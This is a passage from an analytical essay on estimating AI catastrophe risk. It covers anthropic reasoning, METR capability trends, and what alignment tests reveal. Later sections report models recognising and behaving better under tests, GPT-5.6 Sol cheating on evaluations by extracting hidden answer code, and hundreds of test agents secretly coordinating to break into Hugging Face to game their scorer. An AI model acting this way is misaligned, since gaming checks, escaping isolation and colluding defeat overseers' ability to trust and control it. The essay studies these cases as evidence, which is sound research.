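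The distinction between private belief and public justification answers some of the defenders' points. Bayesian reasoning may well permit a person to assign a 10 percent probability to existential catastrophe, and even require her to act on it, while her fellow citizens may still reject it as a ground for law. But the distinction does not automatically favour leaving AI companies unregulated. People who reasonably believe that a new system might kill them could say that its developer is imposing something on them too. Whether exposing people to a disputed risk counts as coercion is a question for political philosophy that a better estimate of the risk would not answer.

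### Humanity's survival as evidence

One piece of evidence about the risk of human extinction is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) discusses a model in which natural causes give humanity a constant yearly chance of dying out. If that chance were 7 in 100,000, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years would be e^(−14), or about one in a million. If it were 1 in 100 million, survival would have been almost certain. Our survival therefore seems to favour the lower rate by about a million to one.

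Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that humanity's survival so far does not by itself show that the risk of existential catastrophe is low. Any observers who look into their own past will find that their species has survived, however dangerous that past was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses supervolcanoes to illustrate the problem. Suppose an enormous eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 Earths observed over one such period, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. People are therefore still alive on 550 Earths, and only 50 of those, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their records. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger this factor, and for events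 that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues would have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Physicists had argued that particle colliders can't trigger the collapse of the vacuum, because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon with greater energy than colliders produce for about 4.5 billion years and both still exist. Ćirković and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since we could not have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this selection effect by using the date of the Earth's formation as evidence. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce them before disaster struck. Because the Earth formed late, Tegmark and Bostrom infer with 95 percent confidence that such catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

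Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake, because a person should respond to the evidence she has, and it doesn't matter in itself that she could not have had different evidence. He gives the example of a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Usually her catch is not evidence about whether the pond has small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, the fact that people exist at all after so long is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

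A calculation with the supervolcano shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption, which people survived. The calculation compares a true chance of an eruption of 1/2 per period with a chance of 1/11, again with a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption.

| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
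|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| The record has one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses only the middle row and, starting from even odds, ends up 80 percent sure that the chance is 1/2. If she used the bottom row, as Thomas does, she would end up about 1 percent sure. Thomas argues that people who see an anthropic shadow neglect a base rate, because they correct for survival without first counting it as evidence. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes only the record that survivors should expect if they already know that the chance is 1/2.

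He supports this by imagining a Martian historian, whose existence never depended on eruptions on Earth. She can clearly count the survival of Earthlings as evidence about the danger from volcanoes. An Earthling who knows everything she knows differs from her only in knowing that he is the one on Earth, and it is hard to see why that should change his estimate of the danger.

Thomas expects controversy over one assumption in this argument, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe several rival rules. The self-indication assumption counts a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, which has the odd effect of favouring crowded universes. Under the self-sampling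 assumption, a person reasons as if she had been picked at random from a population of observers. She must then decide which population, so the reference class problem returns. Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines an existence term with a sampling term, and argue that the choice of population does not affect substantive conclusions if the population is large enough. They leave the formal theory for later work.

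A prior for AI catastrophe depends little on whether past survival counts as evidence of low risk. Nobody has lived alongside superhuman AI, so there is no period of survival to count. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor guide to hazards that people create. The nearest substitute is humanity's survival since 1945 alongside nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. If these had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving 81 years. Even counting this survival in full therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 in favour of a negligible risk over a 1 percent annual risk.

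### Using a set of priors

A person who can't justify choosing a single prior might keep several and update each of them. Suppose she considers priors of 0.01, 1 and 10 percent for an AI catastrophe all defensible, and then sees evidence that favours catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 10. The table shows the results for this ratio and for a ratio of 1,000.

| Prior | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
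|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 99% |

Every probability in the set has moved in the right direction, but they have not come closer together. The highest odds are still 1,111 times the lowest, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number. In percentage points, the range has grown. Someone reporting it honestly would say she used to think the risk was between 0.01 and 10 percent and now thinks it is between 0.1 and 53 percent.

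If the set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, she learns nothing, because the updated set contains all the same probabilities. A likelihood ratio of 10, for example, raises a prior of 0.1 percent to 1 percent and a prior of 50 percent to 91 percent, and every other posterior between 0 and 1 also follows from some prior in the set. She can learn only if she excludes extreme priors at the start, and for that she needs the kind of reason she was hoping to do without.

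A narrower set of priors can still guide action when they all lead to the same decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safety measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth buying if its price is less than 500 times the probability of catastrophe. At a price of 0.04 units, the threshold is 0.008 percent, and every prior in the table exceeds it. At a price of 60, the threshold is 12 percent, and none of them does. At a price of 1, the threshold is 0.2 percent, and only some of them do. This is still true after an update with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the lowest prior to only 0.1 percent.

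For that middle range she needs another rule, and the obvious candidates let the prior at one end of the set determine her choice. If she acts whenever action is justified under any prior in the set, she behaves exactly like a person whose prior is 10 percent. If she adopts Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a policy be helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible", she rejects any policy that isn't justified under the lowest prior. Both rules are consistent, but neither settles the argument about priors, because whoever decides where the set ends in effect decides the policy.

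### Planning without an agreed probability

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to wait for agreement on the numbers. They want planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat them as point estimates to optimise around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling its probability. They choose plausible, consequential and demanding scenarios and work out a response to each.

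Sarma and colleagues list measures that are useful in almost any scenario, namely technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other measures, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, make sense only if AGI comes soon. For these, they suggest that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider, for example AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own. They also want forecasts of what would happen under different decisions. Knowing that some event has a 20 percent chance is of little use to an official unless she also knows how a given policy would change it.

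This advice is sensible and suits a situation in which experts' priors differ by factors of 100 or more, but a planner who follows it still relies on probabilities. She has money and staff for only some scenarios, and she uses a rough prior when she calls one "plausible" and leaves out another. Sarma and colleagues recognise a related danger, that vivid talk of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

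Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, as it discloses, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The review itself recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

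## Whether capability trends give stable likelihoods

The trend in measured capability, especially METR's time horizons, is the evidence people cite most in the debate about AI timelines, whatever their priors.

A trend supports simple updates only if its likelihoods are stable, which means that a hypothesis gives the same probability to the same kind of observation whenever someone makes it. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time meets this condition on every flip. A hypothesis about growth predicts a different number each month, so what has to stay the same is the chance of missing the prediction by a given amount. If h(t) is the horizon of the best model t months after some starting date, and d is the doubling time, then

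log₂ h(t) = log₂ h(0) + t/d + error

The likelihoods are stable if d is constant and an error of a given size is equally probable at every date. This requires the measuring instrument to stay the same and AI companies to keep producing progress in the same way.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure the length of most tasks, METR paid professionals to try them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. The curve can be written as

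P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80 percent horizon of only 1.2 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

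### An update on one measurement

In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. Suppose a person considers two hypotheses, that horizons double every seven months or every four. Starting from 60 minutes, they predict

60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes

60 × 2^(9/4) ≈ 285 minutes

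METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If we treat it as a 95 percent interval with normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is ln(729/170) / 3.92, or about 0.37. The measured 320 minutes is then 2.1 standard deviations above the slower prediction and 0.3 above the faster one. The likelihood ratio is exp[(2.1² − 0.3²) / 2], or about 9 to 1 in favor of the faster trend. Someone who gave that trend a 25 percent probability beforehand should raise it to about 75 percent.

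If the true error is twice as large, the exponent shrinks by a factor of four and the ratio falls to 1.7. The same person should then move only to 36 percent. There are good reasons to think 0.37 is too small. The starting value of 60 minutes has its own interval, from 32 to 106 minutes, and including that error as if it were independent lowers the original ratio to 3.7. METR tested both models on many of the same tasks, so some of the error probably cancels. But individual models would scatter around a trend even if METR measured them perfectly, which lowers the ratio further.

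A hypothesis gets credit for predicting a result only if nobody used that result to construct the hypothesis. The four-month hypothesis meets this condition because METR's original report had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, although *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, points out that this rested on only six data points. The January table also gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR fitted that rate to a set of models that includes Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 cannot count in its favour, and only later models can test it.

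### When the measuring instrument changes

For the January table, METR used a new version of the test suite, with 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 revised. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have timed human completions. Some horizons changed considerably even though the models were the same. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because METR re-estimated fewer models but mainly because of the changes to the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different underlying trend.

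The strength of the evidence changed more than the trend did. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. From these figures, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 2 to 1 for the faster trend. A person who had already updated on the old figures should replace the old ratio of 2 with the new ratio of 9, because multiplying them would count the same two models twice.

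In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old procedure penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. If the full 20 percent applied to Opus 4.5 and nothing else changed, the ratio of 9 would fall to 3.

In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR looked for other choices that might matter, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

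| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Cap the length of every task at eight hours | 10–15 percent lower for recent models |
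| Correct for errors in the lengths of tasks | Perhaps 30 percent lower for frontier models, but anything from 0 to 60 percent is possible |

The second row is odd because giving the model a better record on easy tasks shortens its horizon. A few failures on very short tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and without them it can fall more steeply and reach 50 percent sooner. The result for private tasks depends mostly on a handful of public optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

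Most of these changes reduce the horizon, but METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, and that only 14 tasks in the original suite were that long. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

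That is probably too pessimistic about the trend as a whole. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount has no effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better evidence about how fast models are improving than about how close they are to a particular threshold. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift the estimated date of reaching a threshold by almost five months.

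An error that varies with task length does not cancel out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data. His check also used METR's tasks, and when METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by about 20 percent.

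Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

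This could explain part of the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of roughly six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes about nine months later. Over the next nine months, the horizon grew only about fivefold. Even if underlying ability improved at a constant rate, the horizon might well double faster for a time while models crossed the easy region. Three models can't establish this, but a forecaster who extrapolates from 2024 should take it into account.

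### Tests that models exhaust or exploit

A test loses its value as evidence when models pass nearly all of it. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR called it "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On such a suite, hypotheses that predict horizons of 40 and 200 hours assign almost the same probability to success on nearly every task, so observing that result gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

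Cheating adds further uncertainty to horizon estimates. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

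Leaked test questions, known as contamination, change the likelihood in a similar way. Suppose a model with some ability has an 80 percent chance of a high score and a model without it has a 10 percent chance, giving a likelihood ratio of 8. If there is a 30 percent chance that the questions leaked, and a leak would give a model without the ability an 80 percent chance of that score, then its overall chance becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31 percent, and the ratio falls to 2.6. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests, and say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. People who keep using the likelihoods from a benchmark's first months will therefore tend to overestimate how strongly later scores support the ability.

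METR has since changed its tests again. In September, METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Longer tasks should help with saturation, but a horizon from the new suite is comparable with one from January only if METR has measured some of the same models on both suites.

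### When the process changes

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would still have to judge which past months the coming ones will resemble. The January table gives a doubling time for each of three periods. The right-hand column below uses each doubling time to extrapolate from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to one of 2,000 hours, roughly one working year.

| Models included | Doubling time | One-year horizon reached |
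|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | December 2027 |

A forecaster cannot choose between these periods from a statistical fit alone, and also needs a view about what caused the faster growth and whether that cause will last. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. On that view, companies have been shifting money into a method they had barely used, and they can make that shift only once. The 89-day rate would then be a poor guide to 2028, even if it describes 2024 and 2025 correctly.

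Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026. An index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. If that is right, the doubling time depends on how capable the models already are. "Every seven months" and "every four months" would then both be false, just as every listed bias was false for the coin.

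Politics could also change the process. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considers very rapid progress in 2027 a realistic possibility but notes that companies or governments may agree to slow development. Under such an agreement, horizons would grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the remaining technical problems. Someone who took the slower growth as evidence that AI research was getting harder would be using a likelihood that assumes no such agreement.

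### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

People disagree most about whether growth will be exponential, with each doubling taking the same amount of time, or faster. This difference was central to an argument about AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. Its accompanying quantitative model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder".

An example shows why the shape matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

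4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

which never exceeds 40 months, however large n becomes. Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, the curve reaches a one-year horizon in June 2027 and becomes infinite a year later. An ordinary four-month doubling reaches one year only in October 2028. (No real quantity becomes infinite, so such a curve can hold only for a while.)

Measurements so far hardly distinguish the accelerating curve from the exponential. For Opus 4.5, the accelerating curve predicts 321 minutes and the exponential 285. If the measurement error is taken from METR's interval, the measured 320 minutes gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. Opus 4.6 adds little, because its interval is so wide that the ratio is only about 1.2. A person's posterior for the accelerating curve is therefore almost the same as her prior.

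titotal criticised the AI 2027 model largely on these grounds, arguing that its faster-than-exponential growth had no empirical support and that its particular curve was arbitrary. He also showed how differently shaped curves could fit the same history. If a forecaster can choose both the curve and its parameters, agreement with past data is weak evidence for the forecast, because she could have made many other forecasts agree equally well.

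Kokotajlo and a co-author replied that some of the criticism was correct, and awarded titotal $500 for the errors he had found. They dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. But they maintained that no forecast can include every important factor without some intuitive estimates, and that publishing a model at least lets others criticize those estimates. Their main conceptual argument for accelerating growth was that extending a horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than from one day to ten. They had originally given faster-than-exponential growth a 45 percent probability, before accounting for AI's help with research. Their updated model gave a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. They thought that someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that the trend would not accelerate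 on its own should still put that probability above 10 percent.

Another critic objected that the terms for accelerating growth almost entirely determined the result, and that the inputs for computation and current capabilities hardly mattered. The co-author doubted this but agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. Other participants thought the model was best understood as a check that its creators' broader beliefs did not conflict with known trends.

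That last description seems the fairest. The model can show that a superhuman coder by 2027 is consistent with the data, but it adds little evidence for that date beyond its creators' judgments. Readers who already trust those judgments should not count the model's output as an additional reason to expect that date. However, titotal's criticism does not make the exponential a neutral default. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. This is some evidence against strong acceleration in that period. But extending the exponential to horizons of months or years assumes that those doublings will be as hard as the earlier ones, which nobody has measured.

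### What a long horizon would mean

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster also has to say how long a horizon is enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one year, which removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). With the three doubling times in METR's January table, this brings the date forward by about ten, seven or five months, without any new measurement of a model.

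He may have had good reasons for changing the requirement, but it is a belief about how performance on test tasks relates to the work of a software company, and METR's horizons are not direct evidence about that relation. Anyone who infers from his new date that models improved faster than he expected would be updating on something he did not observe. It would help if forecasters reported separately how much of each revision comes from the trend and how much from the requirement.

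METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the project might need much less time.

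OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

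In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from these and similar data from Google that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. A rough calculation supports the first claim. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

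Whether the gap is growing depends on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's 50 percent horizon, calculated in this way, doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon, on which Naam bases his claim about growth, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both figures are far below two hours, where the data begin, so they are little more than guesses. As the agents improved, employees may also have given them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

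If performance on real work lags behind performance on METR's tasks by a constant factor of eight, an automated coder arrives three doublings later than METR's chart suggests, or one year later at four months per doubling. If the factor keeps growing, the delay is longer, but we can't tell how much longer by extrapolating the chart alone.

The open-ended tasks in METR's November update address part of this problem. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below". That is evidence of progress on work that requires judgment, but forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify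 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

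## What a model's behaviour shows about its alignment

METR's horizons measure what AI models can do. Most arguments for an AI catastrophe also depend on what a very capable model would try to do, and the main evidence about that is how current models behave. A model is aligned, roughly, if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and keeps to the limits they set. Before releasing a model, developers test it in situations where it could deceive someone or break a rule, and publish the results in a system card.

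Behavioural tests of alignment are hard to interpret because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The likelihood of good behaviour in a test then depends on both the model's alignment and its ability to detect the test.

### Passing a test that the model recognises

Take a person who gives a new model a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and a test that an aligned model would pass 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 50 percent of the time, a pass lowers her probability to

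(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12 percent

If a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 94 percent of the time, the same pass lowers her probability only to 19.8 percent. The test report would be the same in both cases, so she needs other evidence to know which update is right.

In practice a model may recognise some tests and not others. If r is the share it recognises, then

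P(pass | misaligned) = r × P(pass | misaligned, recognised) + (1 − r) × P(pass | misaligned, not recognised)

The table assumes that a misaligned model passes 95 percent of the tests it recognises and 50 percent of the rest.

| Share of tests recognised | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% |
| 20.6% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 19.2% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

The top two rows use figures that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025. During one experimental training run, the measured rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On these assumptions, the rise makes a pass only slightly weaker evidence of alignment, and a pass becomes nearly worthless as evidence only when a model recognises most tests.

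Models may recognise tests more often than measurements show. Researchers often count how frequently a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, which misses recognition that it does not put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that developers underestimate test recognition for this reason among others. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the card's methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

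Newer system cards report more recognition of being tested. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant recognition of being tested, which the model does not always verbalise. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the measurements can conflict. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 verbalised recognition more than its recent predecessors, but results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

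An aligned model could recognise every test and behave the same in all of them, so recognition alone is not a sign of misalignment. Testing whether behaviour changes when recognition is weaker is more informative. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a system card from April 2026, reports that Anthropic tried this by altering a model's internal activity. The altered model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

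Steady behaviour after the alteration is better evidence of alignment than an ordinary pass, but how much better depends on how well the alteration stopped the model recognising tests. Suppose an aligned model would behave this steadily with probability 0.9, and a misaligned model that no longer recognised tests would do so with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio in favour of alignment is then 3. If there is only an even chance that the alteration removed recognition, and a misaligned model that still recognised tests would behave just like an aligned one, the probability for a misaligned model rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

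A pass is also weaker evidence of alignment if the developer trained the model on similar situations, because both an aligned and a misaligned model would probably have learned to handle them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) originally left unclear whether this applied to its tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card to specify which tests it had constructed after training and to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even so, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay, finds several of the card's claims about alignment unjustified.

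### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

Suppose aligned models pass 99.9 percent of tests of a certain kind and misaligned models pass 95 percent. A pass then lowers the odds of misalignment by about 5 percent, because 95 / 99.9 is about 0.95. A failure multiplies the odds by 50, because misaligned models fail 5 percent of the time and aligned ones 0.1 percent. Someone who starts with a 20 percent probability of misalignment should go down to 19.2 percent after a pass or up to 93 percent after a failure. It would take about 78 passes to cancel one failure, and more if the passes are correlated, as they would be if a model that recognises one test usually recognises similar ones.

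A person who reacts strongly to failures and hardly at all to passes may therefore be reasoning correctly. But she must give passes some weight. If misaligned models fail more often than aligned ones, they pass less often, so a pass is at least slight evidence of alignment. This is an instance of a rule of belief updating called conservation of expected evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." He replies that evidence doesn't work that way.

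The ratio of 50 depends on aligned models almost never failing, which is doubtful for artificial scenarios. A model might misread an ambiguous instruction, or treat an obviously invented situation as a game without stakes. If aligned models failed 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, the ratio would be only 5, and a failure would raise a 20 percent probability of misalignment to 56 percent. Some of Anthropic's results fit this possibility. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that misbehaviour tended to be higher where test recognition was higher across six versions of the alteration experiment. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. Six data points are too few to establish a pattern, but test recognition can evidently make failures harder to interpret too.

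### What helpful models are evidence of

Some people see today's models as evidence that alignment is tractable. The models follow complicated instructions, usually understand what people mean, and refuse many harmful requests, and developers can reuse the methods that achieved this. Anthropic's results also count against the idea that alignment becomes harder as models become more capable. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low.

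Others think such behaviour is weak evidence about systems able to take power. Carlsmith mentions "King Lear problems", after the king whose daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom and then turn him out. A model that cannot take power has little to gain from trying, so it might behave well whatever its goals. People who hold this view can also attribute Anthropic's trend to more capable models being better at recognising tests.

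The evidence of helpful models is worth more against some theories than others. Consider three, with illustrative numbers.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of helpful models today | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods will keep working | 40% | 0.9 | 50% |
| Good behaviour lasts only while models lack power | 40% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Models misbehave visibly at every stage | 20% | 0.2 | 6% |

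Optimists are right that this is evidence for tractability, because it raises the probability that current methods will keep working from 40 to 50 percent. But nearly all of that gain is probability lost by the theory of visible misbehaviour. Someone who had already dismissed that theory and split her probability evenly between the other two would raise her estimate only from 50 to 53 percent.

To separate the two remaining theories, people have to look for observations on which they differ before any system can take power. Reasonable versions of each make these predictions now:

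| Observation | Current methods will keep working | Good behaviour lasts only without power |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers weaken test recognition | Behaviour changes little, even in more capable models | Behaviour gets worse, especially in more capable models |
| Developers give models more access and less supervision | Misbehaviour stays rare and mostly follows mistakes in training | Misbehaviour becomes more common as opportunities grow |
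| Developers train a fault away | The fault also disappears in unfamiliar situations | The fault disappears mainly in situations like those used in training |

The limited evidence from the alteration experiment slightly favours the optimists on the first row. A pessimist could say that her theory makes no predictions until a model is powerful enough to act, but then today's evidence could not support her theory either, as with Yudkowsky's theory and language models. Carlsmith objects to people who later claim credit for predictions their theory had supposedly not made, but he takes seriously the risk that things will look fine until shortly before they go very wrong.

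The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence. thezvi expects the true risk to keep rising as models improve, and thinks "no big disaster yet" offsets the rise only modestly. That seems right, because a year without disaster is evidence about next year's models only to the extent that they resemble this year's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specified software flaw. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. They ran mostly on an unreleased research model and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol.

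*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They hoped to learn from data at Hugging Face how the automated scorer worked.

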